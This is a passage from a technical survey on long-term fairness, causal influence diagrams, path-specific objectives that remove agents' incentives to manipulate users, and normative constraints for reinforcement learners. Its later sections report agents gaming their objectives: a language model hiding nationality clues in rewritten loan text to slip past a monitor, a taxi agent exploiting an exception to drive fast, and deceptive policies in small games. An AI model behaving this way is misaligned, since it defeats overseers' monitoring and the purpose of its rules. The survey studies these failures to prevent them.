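Here do(π, s) means that the decision-maker adopts policy π and the sensitive attribute is set to s. If the gain is the change in a credit score, this requirement preserves existing gaps. Two groups that start 50 points apart and each gain 30 points will still be 50 points apart.

Lear and Zhang divide the difference in gains into a direct effect of the policy, a delayed effect through people's later circumstances, and a remainder due only to the environment. This helps show when short-term and long-term fairness conflict. They cite earlier work in which banning any direct influence of the sensitive attribute could prevent long-term fairness, because closing a gap may require treating the groups differently. Their own analysis suggests that "benefit fairness", a short-term requirement about the outcomes of decisions, need not conflict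 with long-term fairness. To train a policy, they subtract a fixed multiple of the squared difference in gains from the objective, so a high enough reward can still outweigh unfairness.

A lender also has missing data because it never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that measuring fairness only among accepted applicants can be badly misleading. Equal opportunity, for example, compares the approval rates of people who would repay across groups. Among accepted applicants, that rate is 100% in every group, so the measured gap is always zero.

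The lender can use a model to predict the missing outcomes, but the model's errors then distort the measurement. For the gap between two groups' repayment rates, Valdrighi and colleagues prove that

measured gap = true gap + (r₁ε₁ − r₀ε₀)

where r is the share of a group that the lender rejects and ε is the model's average error for those people. Suppose the model overestimates repayment among rejected applicants by 10 percentage points in both groups, and the lender rejects 50% of group 1 and 20% of group 0. The distortion is 5 − 2 = 3 points. If group 1's true repayment rate is 3 points lower, the measured gap is zero. An algorithm that learns to reduce the measured gap could exploit such errors without making anything fairer.

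The true gap stays within 4 points at every step if the measured gap and the distortion each stay within 2. The lender cannot observe the distortion, so Valdrighi and colleagues bound it using similar applicants whom the lender accepted in earlier rounds. This works poorly for types of applicant the lender has almost never accepted, so their algorithm encourages policies that occasionally accept such people. In partly simulated environments, the algorithm achieved fairness and performance comparable to an agent that could see every true outcome. To learn about rarely accepted applicants, a real lender would have to make some loans that it expects to lose money on.

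## Removing an agent's incentive to influence something

Path-specific fairness limits how much a person's race influences a decision along chosen causal paths. The same method can limit what an agent gains by influencing a person. Suppose a system that recommends posts receives a reward for every click. It can get clicks by suggesting posts the user already likes, or by changing what the user likes. Its designers may want it to get clicks only in the first way.

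### Diagrams with decisions and utilities

A causal influence diagram is a causal diagram with three types of node. Chance nodes represent facts about the environment, decision nodes represent the agent's choices, and utility nodes represent what the agent maximises. An arrow into a decision node means that the agent has that information when it chooses, and every other arrow stands for a causal influence. The recommender's choice of posts influences clicks by two routes:

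- posts → clicks;
- posts → user's later opinions → clicks.

Decision analysts developed influence diagrams to help people choose well. Everitt and colleagues use them to predict what a system will do if training makes it good at maximising its utility. Their results cover a single decision, which can be the choice of a whole policy for an MDP.

### The incentive to respond

A policy responds to a variable if setting the variable to a different value would change the decision in some cases. A variable has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to it. This incentive can be desirable, since an agent should respond to its shutdown button, but it is a concern when the variable is a sensitive attribute.

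In an example from Everitt and colleagues, a university's program predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. Race influences which school an applicant attended, and the school influences their education and therefore their grades. Gender has no effect on grades. The test for a response incentive has two steps:

1. Delete the arrow into the decision from every observation that carries no information about the utility, given the decision and the agent's other observations.
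2. Look for a chain of arrows from the variable to the decision. A response incentive is possible only if such a chain remains.

The first step requires only the diagram. An observation adds no information about the utility if something blocks every path between them. A known variable blocks a path if it is an intermediate step or a common cause on that path. A common effect blocks a path if neither it nor any of its consequences is known.

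In the example, the first step deletes the arrow from gender and keeps the one from high school. The chain race → high school → prediction remains, so the diagram allows a response incentive on race but not on gender.

Everitt and colleagues prove that all optimal policies violate counterfactual fairness for an attribute if and only if the attribute has a response incentive. Without a response incentive, at least one optimal policy is fair, but others may not be. For instance, a predictor could use gender to choose between two equally good predictions. Hiding the high school from the program would remove the response incentive on race but leave the program with less information for predicting grades.

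### The incentive to control

An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable X if, for every optimal policy, some alternative action d makes these two quantities differ:

E[U, with X as it would have been under d] ≠ E[U]

Both sides are averages given what the agent has observed. On the left, the agent still takes its usual action, but X takes the value it would have had after d. If this changes the expected utility, the agent's influence on X contributes to or detracts from its success.

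A comment on Armstrong and Gorman's *Counterfactual control incentives* (2021) gives a numerical example. A site suggests five posts in turn, and the user leaves at the first one they don't click. They click on a post about cats with probability 50% and on a post about pandas with probability 40%. But clicking on one panda post makes them so fond of pandas that they click on every later panda post.

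| Subject of all five posts | Expected clicks | Expected clicks if tastes stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Cats | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Pandas | 2.00 | 0.66 |

A system that maximises clicks shows the user panda posts. If the user's tastes had developed as they would have with cat posts, the panda posts would earn 0.66 clicks. This differs from the number of clicks they earn with the tastes that panda posts produce, so the system has a control incentive on the user's tastes.

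The graphical test for this incentive is whether a chain of arrows leads from the decision through X to the utility. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) explains why the chain has to start at the decision. Under an earlier definition, an agent had the incentive whenever it would benefit from setting X, so a chess program counted as having an incentive to make its opponent resign at once even if the program could not do so.

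Both tests are more useful for ruling out incentives than for establishing them. If the required chain is missing from a diagram, no model with that diagram contains the incentive. If the chain is present, some of those models contain it, but the real system may not be one of them. The tests also don't measure how strong an incentive is.

### Computing utility as if tastes had not been influenced

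In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) protect users' tastes by leaving effects that pass through those tastes out of the calculation of utility. Rewarding the system for encouraging the right tastes would require somebody to decide what users ought to like. They call part of the state delicate if it is hard to specify a reward for it and deliberately influencing it could easily do harm. Political beliefs are one example, and the market price of an asset is another, because deliberately influencing it may be illegal.

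Let Z(a) be the way the delicate part would develop after action a, and let ā be a default action. The two objectives are then:

- ordinary objective: maximise E[U(a, Z(a))];
- path-specific objective: maximise E[U(a, Z(ā))].

Everything outside the delicate part still responds to the agent's actual choice. Strictly, the path-specific effect of a is U(a, Z(ā)) − U(ā, Z(ā)), but the subtracted term is the same for every a, so it does not affect which action is best.

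For the recommender, the procedure is as follows:

1. Draw the diagram and mark the user's tastes as delicate. Loyalty to the site can stay outside the delicate part, since a site may legitimately earn it through good service.
2. Choose a default policy and simulate how the user's tastes would develop under it.
3. For each possible choice of posts, compute the expected clicks as if tastes had developed that way.
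4. Train the system to maximise the result.

If tastes stay the same under the default, the last column of the table gives the scores, and the system shows cats. If the default policy showed pandas, panda posts would again score 2.00 and the system would choose them.

Farquhar and colleagues prefer a default based on a trusted policy, but this requires a good simulation. Designers can also use a rule for how tastes usually change, or keep tastes fixed at their present values. The default must not depend on the agent's own action, because that would restore the path of influence the designers are trying to remove.

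When effects extend over several steps, even unlimited experiments cannot generally determine the path-specific objective, because one action would have to influence most of the state while a different action influenced the delicate part. A simulator can combine the two, but without one the designer needs further assumptions. Farquhar and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate estimate removes the incentive, as long as it treats the delicate part as independent of the agent's action. But an inaccurate estimate may make the agent perform worse or have undesirable side effects.

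### An ice-cream and a recommender

In the first test, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns a reward of 1 and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and earns 10. Farquhar and colleagues marked the person's position as delicate and computed the reward as if the person were still on the path. Pushing then gains nothing, so the agent takes the long path.

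If the person ends up in the river for another reason, the agent takes the short path. An agent that acted at random 10% of the time sometimes pushed the person in by accident and then took the short path. It earned 1.43 on average, or 0.9 after subtracting 11 for each push. The method removes only the incentive to push the person in, so it doesn't give the agent a reason to rescue them.

The second test simulated content recommendation with 10 types of user and 10 types of article over 2,000 steps. Users became more interested in whatever they were shown, and satisfied users visited more often. Every 10 steps, copies of the best recommenders replaced the worst. This favoured recommenders that made users' tastes more predictable. Farquhar and colleagues used the path-specific objective to decide which recommenders to copy.

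Over 100 runs, all three kinds of default reduced the drift in users' tastes without meaningfully reducing accuracy. Loyalty changed about as much as before, as intended. A default based on a policy of random recommendations did slightly better than the others. Each version added less than 15% to the training time.

Users' tastes still drifted, because every recommendation increased interest in its subject. Even random recommendations caused some drift, and accurate ones caused more by repeatedly showing users the same subjects. An agent with a path-specific objective no longer gains by changing the delicate part, but may still change it as a side effect.

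### Removing the incentive or forbidding the change

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a penalty of 11 for each push would also have kept the first agent on the long path. A penalty would work better if there were a third path worth 2 that always knocked the person into the river as a side effect. The path-specific agent would take that path because the reward of 2 does not depend on where the person ends up, whereas the penalty would reduce the path's value to −9.

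The path-specific objective is more suitable than a penalty on changed tastes when the change may be harmless or even welcome. Suppose a user clicks on a useful article about growing vegetables and becomes fonder of gardening. The penalty would discourage the system from recommending the article, but the path-specific objective would not.

*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) compares path-specific objectives with a shield that rejects deceptive policies during training. In one game, an agent that is strong 90% of the time can defend or retreat, and an opponent attacks if the agent retreats. The agent earns 2 for avoiding attack and 1 for defending when strong or retreating when weak. Always defending hides its weakness and earns 2.9 on average, while the honest policy of defending only when strong earns 2.8. The agent learned the honest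 policy under both methods.

In the other game, the agent knows a number that another player has to bet on, and it earns a reward only by influencing the bet. The path-specific objective removed all influence on the other player, so the agent learned nothing. The shield did better because it blocked deceptive messages but allowed honest ones. However, it needed a safe policy to start from, and it checked every possible situation, which is practical only in very small games.

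### When the delicate part is hard to separate

Armstrong and Gorman object that the calculation may require a combination of circumstances that never occurs. In their example, a mobile game matches new players with skilled opponents so that the new players will buy expensive weapons. A player who loses to someone with a flashy mace starts to overrate maces, but also learns how to use one. The designers mark the player's ranking of weapons as delicate, but not the player's skill.

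To score this match, the agent has to predict what a player would buy if they had learned to use a mace but had not started to overrate it. If the two changes always occur together, the data include no such player. In one model that fits the data, players buy maces because of the changed ranking, and using this model removes the agent's incentive as intended. In another, players buy maces because they are skilled with them, and an agent that uses this model still chooses the opponent with the mace, as it did before the designers changed its objective.

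The framework's developers replied that an agent with no control incentive over a variable can still affect it as a side effect, and that they had added the word "instrumental" to make this clearer. Armstrong and Gorman answered that the problem is worse than side effects, because the agent can learn to act as if it were deliberately manipulating the player. Their example does not contradict the theorem about incentives, but it shows that the theorem is a poor guide to behaviour when the agent's model cannot separate the variables.

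Farquhar and colleagues respond by making safety conditional on stability, meaning that influence the agent has no incentive to exert is unlikely to do harm. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable because people already encounter pressure from many directions. But they also describe a user for whom the most interesting content happens to be radicalising. They regard proving stability as an open problem, although a single example can show that a system is unstable.

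The method also requires a correct diagram. Everitt and colleagues point out that many of the arrows follow from the designers' choices about the agent's objective and inputs. This helps with the arrows into the decision and utility nodes, but not with those between a user's beliefs, knowledge and tastes. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that it is often unclear how to divide the world into variables, and that deciding which parts are delicate is an ethical choice.

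### Training that ignores later rewards

Cutting causal routes has since been used to train language models. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) address reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward by behaving in ways its designers do not want. Their method trains the agent to maximise, at each step, only the immediate reward plus an overseer's approval, which reflects how useful the overseer expects the action to be later. They prove that an ordinary agent can have a control incentive on all later states and rewards, while an agent trained this way has none beyond the current step.

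In one experiment, a version of Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided each case from the rewritten text. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide clues about nationality in the text, for example by describing the same finances more negatively. It almost never triggered a monitor that penalised mentions of nationality, but changing only the nationality on the original applications greatly reduced its score. With MONA, the model scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and the same change made no difference.

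The results depended on where the approval came from. When a frozen copy of the model made the loan decision and the copy's success determined the approval, the clues returned. The text could again affect the reward through a later decision. MONA also leaves an incentive to mislead the overseer within a single step, and it prevents agents from learning good strategies the overseer does not recognise as good. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, whose failures they considered easier to monitor.

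Other researchers use the diagrams without changing how they train the agent. In *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (2025), a language-model agent draws a causal influence diagram of its task, uses it to choose actions and revises it as it learns more. The diagram may help the agent anticipate harm, but only if the agent draws it correctly. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses the same type of diagram to state the problem of getting an AI system to reveal what it knows.

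*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) calls incentive analysis descriptive because it takes a causal diagram as given and derives the agent's incentives from it. The paper proposes instead adding incentives to a running agent and measuring whether its behaviour changes. These measurements would complement the graphical tests, which concern optimal policies, because a trained agent may be far from optimal. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes incentives from intentions. An instrumental control incentive depends on whether controlling a variable would make a difference to optimal policies, while an intention depends on the agent's reasons for choosing its policy.

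## Ethical and legal norms as constraints

A path-specific objective removes an agent's reason to influence something, but laws and moral rules usually govern what an agent does regardless of its reasons. Deontic logic is the study of norms, which are statements that some p is obligatory (written O(p)), permitted (P(p)) or forbidden (F(p)). Forbidding p is the same as requiring not-p.

A shield can enforce a simple ban, but most norms belong to larger systems. Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, gives an example from traffic law. Drivers may not proceed at a red light, but they may turn right if it is safe. To follow these rules, a self-driving car needs the information that turning right counts as proceeding, that the permission overrides the ban, and that passing within a metre of another object counts as unsafe. The first and third of these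 are constitutive norms, which define one thing as counting as another.

Norms can also conflict. Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter (2023), in *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints*, discuss a parent who has promised to meet a friend for dinner but whose child needs to go to hospital. The parent cannot fulfil both obligations and needs to know which takes priority. Hatschka and colleagues also point out that norms, unlike most other constraints, typically allow for the possibility of violation. Contrary-to-duty obligations are norms that specify what must be done once another norm has been broken.

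### One forbidden room

Suppose a hospital robot must not enter a certain room, but if it does enter, it must move slowly.

| What the robot does | "Do not enter" | "If you enter, go slowly" | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays out | kept | does not apply | best |
| Enters slowly | broken | kept | second |
| Enters fast | broken | broken | worst |

The plain safety rule "never be in the room" does not distinguish between the last two rows. If somebody pushes the robot through the door, the rule is already broken, so a shield built on it gives no preference to a slow crossing over a fast one. Adding "never move fast in the room" does not help, because the robot breaks the combined rule as soon as it enters. A shield that enforced only the speed limit would slow the robot down but would not stop it from entering.

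Adding two penalties together can fail in other ways. Suppose the designer subtracts 10 from the robot's reward for every second in the room and another 10 for every second of fast movement there. A slow crossing takes six seconds and loses 60, while a fast one takes two seconds and loses 40, so a robot that has to cross the room will go fast. Subtracting 10 once for entering and 10 once for going fast correctly favors the slow crossing, but the robot will still break the ban if the reward for entering is large enough. If a delivery earns 15, for example, the robot gains 5 by entering slowly. A larger penalty only raises the reward needed for the robot to enter.

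Standard deontic logic, the best-known system, also fails here. *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (2020) explains that this logic treats something as obligatory if it is true in every ideal world. A world with the robot in the room is not ideal, however slowly the robot moves, so the logic needs several levels of better and worse worlds. Adding "the robot must enter slowly" as a second obligation would create a contradiction, because entering slowly implies entering, so the logic would require the robot to enter.

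A contrary-to-duty obligation also differs from an exception. In a standard example that Hatschka and colleagues analyse, a cottage must not have a fence, any fence it does have must be white, and a cottage by the sea may have a fence. An inland cottage with a white fence still breaks the first norm, while a cottage by the sea can have a fence of any colour without breaking a norm. Similarly, if the robot may enter when a patient calls for help, entering then breaks no norm, and the hospital has to decide whether the speed limit still applies.

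An agent that never breaks its main obligation provides no evidence of how it would behave after breaking it. In *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024) therefore put the agent in a state where it has already broken the main obligation, then check whether the contrary-to-duty obligation (the one that applies after a violation) holds. In one of their examples, a robot must keep a medicine cabinet full and, if it is not full, must place an order next.

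### A supervisor that reasons about norms

In 2021, Neufeld and three colleagues introduced a normative supervisor, a separate program that works out which norms apply to an agent at each step. It works as follows:

1. Translate the current state into facts, such as the positions of nearby objects. This requires a way to label states but no model of how the environment changes.
2. Translate the norms into rules of defeasible deontic logic, in which a conclusion can give way to an exception or a rule with higher priority. A permission blocks a prohibition without creating an obligation.
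3. Add the constraint that the agent can take only one action at a time.
4. Pass everything to a theorem prover called SPINdle, which derives what is obligatory and what is forbidden.
5. Remove the forbidden actions from the agent's options. If no permitted action remains, choose one that violates as little of the normative system as possible.

In the 2022 paper, Neufeld also used the supervisor during training. The agent receives a penalty whenever SPINdle can prove that its action is forbidden, and it learns the expected penalties separately from the expected reward. It then either combines the two in a weighted sum or gives strict priority to avoiding violations.

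Neufeld proves that the size of the penalty does not affect which policies are best at avoiding violations. Doubling the penalty doubles every policy's expected total penalty, so their order stays the same. The size therefore doesn't matter for an agent that puts avoiding violations ahead of reward, but the problem of choosing a large enough penalty remains for an agent that adds reward and penalties together.

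The tests used the game Pac-Man, in which the player earns extra points by eating ghosts that have temporarily turned harmless. Pac-Man had a duty to be benevolent. Under further norms, eating a person was not benevolent, and eating a ghost counted as eating a person. Agents trained for 9,000 games in a small game with one ghost and for 300 games in a larger maze with two ghosts. They then played 1,000 test games in each setting.

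| Agent | Small game, won | Small game, score | Small game, ghosts eaten per game | Large maze, won | Large maze, score | Large maze, ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.5% | 442 | 0.851 | 90.8% | 1,546 | 1.669 |
| Trained with penalties | 82.0% | 434 | 0.142 | 91.9% | 1,228 | 0.034 |
| Filtered by the supervisor | 46.6% | 25 | 0 | 91.1% | 1,216 | 0.043 |
| Both | 86.3% | 448 | 0.001 | 90.4% | 1,204 | 0.021 |

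In the small game, filtering the actions of an agent that had learned to eat ghosts prevented violations but ruined its play. Neufeld compares this to a car that finds out only at the boundary of private land that it may not drive through, when learning the norm in advance would have led it to choose another route.

With penalties alone, the agent ate 142 ghosts over 1,000 games in the small maze. Adding the filter reduced this to 1 and slightly increased the share of games won, so nearly all the remaining violations were avoidable, and training had not found the policy with the fewest violations. In the large maze, Neufeld judges penalties more effective than the filter, but the difference between 34 ghosts eaten with penalties and 43 with the filter, over 1,000 games, could easily be due to chance.

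A further test gave Pac-Man explicit permission to eat blue ghosts. In the small game, the trained agent went back to eating them as often as the ordinary one. In the large maze, the permission had no effect. An agent can learn a norm only if its inputs include the distinctions the norm depends on, and this agent's inputs gave the number of nearby ghosts but not their colour. With a separate input for blue ghosts, it ate 0.813 blue ghosts per game and only 0.020 orange ones.

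Neufeld acknowledges that the training method does not handle contrary-to-duty obligations. In the hospital example, the robot must stay out and can take only one action at a time, so entering slowly and entering fast are both forbidden. This conclusion follows strictly and overrides the weaker rule in favour of entering slowly, so both actions receive the same penalty. Neufeld suggests making penalties depend on how much of the normative system an action violates, but leaves open whether an agent could learn from such penalties.

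Hatschka and colleagues represent such obligations with answer set programming, in which a solver searches for the set of conclusions with the least serious constraint violations. Each constraint has a level and a weight. The solver first minimises violations at the highest level, and uses the weights to compare violations at the same level. A contrary-to-duty obligation becomes a constraint that applies only when the agent has failed to fulfil the main obligation. They also used the method to filter Pac-Man's actions, and report ethically preferable results and performance comparable to that of earlier work.

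### Norms inside policy improvement

A filter checks one action at a time, but some norms apply to everything an agent will do. In *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Makarova and Abbas (2025) look for the policy with the highest reward among those that satisfy such a norm. Their logic, Expected Act Utilitarianism, is a stit ("sees to it that") logic. In this logic, an agent ought to see to it that a condition holds if the condition holds whenever the agent acts to maximise expected value.

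This makes duties depend on values. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, for instance, gave an agent a duty to reach a checkpoint by assigning a high reward to it. A badly chosen reward would therefore create the wrong duties. Makarova and Abbas keep the two apart, so that the reward represents the agent's task and the designer writes the content of the norm directly. The norm can include a probability, such as:

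P≥0.85(¬hazard U goal)

This means that, with probability at least 0.85, the agent reaches the goal without passing through a hazard first. The algorithm has five steps:

1. Find a policy that satisfies the norm.
2. For every state, compute the probability of satisfying the condition from there under the current policy.
3. For each alternative action, compute this probability if the agent takes that action once and then follows the current policy. Rule out actions for which it is below the threshold.
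4. Switch to the remaining action with the highest expected return, if it improves on the current one.
5. Repeat until nothing changes.

Makarova and Abbas state in a theorem that this process ends with a policy that satisfies the norm and cannot be improved by any single permitted change. However, the printed algorithm does not guarantee that the policy keeps satisfying the norm. Suppose a robot must reach its charger with probability at least 0.5. A coin toss sends it into a dead end or a corridor. From the corridor, a careful route always leads to the charger, and a more rewarding route leads there with probability 0.6. With the careful route, the overall probability of success is 0.5, as required. The algorithm allows a switch to the more rewarding route because 0.6 exceeds the threshold, but the overall probability then falls to 0.3. Recomputing the probability from the starting state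 before accepting each change would fix this.

The tests used one environment with four states and another with six, both small enough to find the best policy by checking every policy. In the smaller environment, the algorithm found the best policy in both tests. In the larger one, it got stuck at a value of 26.03, while the best policy that met the norm had a value of 78.71. Makarova and Abbas then let the algorithm sometimes accept a random permitted action. With this change, it found the best policy for a norm about avoiding a hazard in at most 42 of 100 runs.

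They also leave conflicts between norms for later work. If no policy can keep the hospital robot out of the room, the algorithm has no policy to start from, so it never applies a separate rule about entering slowly.

### Stakeholders who argue about a norm

Alcaraz's doctoral thesis, *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), combines a supervisor like Neufeld's with a way to represent disagreement about exceptions. In its system, π-NoCCHIO, each stakeholder has an "avatar", a set of rules for producing arguments about whether a norm applies. In one example, where the norm is that a self-driving taxi must not stop on the road, the taxi company argues that taxis are an exception, and the police argue that the exception does not hold if there is a parking space nearby.

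After each action, a component called the judge does the following for every norm:

1. Turn the new state into facts and collect the arguments these facts support.
2. Combine the avatars' arguments into a graph that records which arguments attack which.
3. Accept every argument that has no attackers or whose attackers all lose to accepted arguments. If two arguments attack each other, a ranking of the stakeholders can decide between them.
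4. Report a violation if the norm survives and the agent has not complied with it.

The taxi takes the most rewarding of the actions with the fewest expected violations, like Neufeld's agent that puts avoiding violations first. Suppose a parking space is near and the speed limit is 50 km/h. Stopping on the road to pick up a passenger is worth 100, driving on at 70 km/h is worth 80, at 50 km/h 60, and at 30 km/h 40. Stopping on the road and driving at 70 km/h each break a norm, so the taxi drives to the parking space at 50 km/h.

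Alcaraz trained a taxi agent for 2 million steps on a grid of 100 squares, with three norms and two avatars. In the basic task, it committed no violations and earned 77 of the 79 points possible without one. In a second version, it earned the maximum of 140.5 points, again without violations. In a third, it learned to respect the speed limit when a simulated human randomly cancelled the exceptions to it. Alcaraz judged the final behaviour by watching a separate run, so the results show that the method can work on a small task but not how reliably.

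The basic system counts a violation at every step, so it again ranks the slow crossing as worse than the fast one. If the hospital robot's six-second crossing takes six steps, it counts as six violations, while the fast crossing breaks two norms for two steps and counts as four. A later chapter of the thesis records only whether the agent will break each norm at all. The slow crossing then counts as one violation and the fast one as two, so the fast crossing is correctly ranked as worse.

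### Moral theories and demonstrations

Designers who do not want to commit to one system of norms can treat the moral theory as a replaceable part. In *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making* (2021), Justin Svegliato, Samer Nashed and Shlomo Zilberstein maximise a policy's value subject to a moral principle that classifies each policy as acceptable or unacceptable. One such principle forbids certain states, and another requires the agent to act as a moral exemplar would. A third limits the expected total penalty for neglected duties, which is the kind of constraint used in a CMDP.

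Another approach is to learn the limits from people who already observe them. Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues did this in 2019 with the "vegan" Pac-Man that Neufeld later adapted. Their system used games in which the player avoided eating ghosts to infer a reward that explained this behaviour, then trained one policy on that reward. It trained a second policy to score points, and another component learned which policy to follow at each step. The designer does not have to write the norm, but the resulting system contains no explicit rule that someone could inspect or amend.

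*Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024) represents the norms to be learned as explicit rules. Some are prohibitions that always apply, such as a ban on emptying an apple orchard, and others are obligations with a deadline, such as paying a cleaner within 30 steps.

Alcaraz raises two objections to a related method that learns obligations from observed behaviour. The method assumes that the people observed obey the norms, and it cannot distinguish a norm from a convenience. People who take goods from a shop usually pay, and people going to the tenth floor usually take the lift, but only paying is an obligation. These objections apply to any method that relies on demonstrations alone.

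### Who chooses the norms

Neufeld takes the norms as given, as do Makarova and Abbas. A critic can object that the most important ethical decision, which norms to adopt, is then made before their methods start. Alcaraz's avatars let several parties contribute, but the designer still decides who gets an avatar and whose argument prevails in a deadlock. The taxi experiments had no avatars for passengers or pedestrians, though Alcaraz notes that a designer could add customers or the city administration.

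One reply is to separate the authority that sets the norms from the developer of the agent. In *Foundations for Restraining Bolts*, De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues (2018) describe an authority that imposes rules on a learning agent, based on its own observations of the world, which can differ from the agent's. They show that, under general conditions, the agent can learn to follow the rules as far as possible while pursuing its own goals. This arrangement makes clear who is responsible for the rules, but it does not make the authority legitimate.

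Written norms are also easier to dispute than a reward function. A patient who objects to the hospital robot's rules can point to the exception that lets it into the room, but would struggle to find the objectionable part of a list of numerical rewards.

### Duties that can be outweighed

Giving norms strict priority can be too strong a constraint. In Neufeld's large maze, the agent that prioritized avoiding violations stayed in its starting position, where it could not eat anyone. Many duties should give way to a sufficiently important reason, as a promise to meet a friend gives way to a child's emergency.

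Constraints can express this if they have levels and weights. Hatschka and colleagues place the duty to the child on a higher level, so no number of dinner appointments can outweigh it. When three small duties together matter as much as one large one, they put all four on the same level, with a weight of 1 for each small duty and 3 for the large one.

Alcaraz instead gives the agent a tolerance margin. Suppose one action has no expected violations and a reward of 10, and another has 0.2 expected violations and a reward of 15. With a margin of 0.3, the agent takes the second action. In a test where the margin allowed one violation, the taxi took a shortcut across the pavement for a higher reward. But the agent applies the margin at each decision, so small allowances can add up over a run, as they do with a δ-shield.

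These methods answer the objection that constraints cannot represent duties of different strength. They do not determine how strong each duty is, so the designer again has to decide how serious it is to break a norm, at least relative to breaking others.

### Obeying a norm and acting well

An agent can comply with every norm and still behave badly. Pac-Man's duty of benevolence, for example, amounts to not eating ghosts, so a Pac-Man that never moves fulfils it. Alcaraz accepts that compliance is narrower than ethics. Ethical decisions often involve compromises between values, whereas a normative agent follows its norms without re-evaluating them. A defender of these methods can reply that compliance is still worth having, because much of the law requires only compliance and an outsider can check it.

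An agent can also comply with a norm while defeating its purpose. In the second version of the taxi task, the agent was not penalized for waiting without a passenger, and it learned to wait until evening before picking one up. A taxi carrying a passenger in the evening counted as late, and late taxis were exempt from the speed limit, so the agent could then drive fast without committing a violation. Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance and compares it to people adopting dogs during the COVID-19 lockdowns so they would be allowed outside.

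Outlawing such behaviour in people could be unfair to those who genuinely wanted a dog. Alcaraz argues that artificial agents have no such rights and can be held to a higher standard. Under the proposed remedy, an agent is responsible for an exception if another available action would have made it less likely. The agent first minimises violations, then minimises the cases in which it disregards a norm because of an exception it is responsible for, and then maximises reward.

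This rule alone can be too strict, because an agent sometimes has a good reason to bring about an exception. Alcaraz's definition therefore excuses an agent that could not have reached one of its main goals in any other compliant way. To apply the definition, the designer has to list those goals and so decide which purposes justify using an exception.
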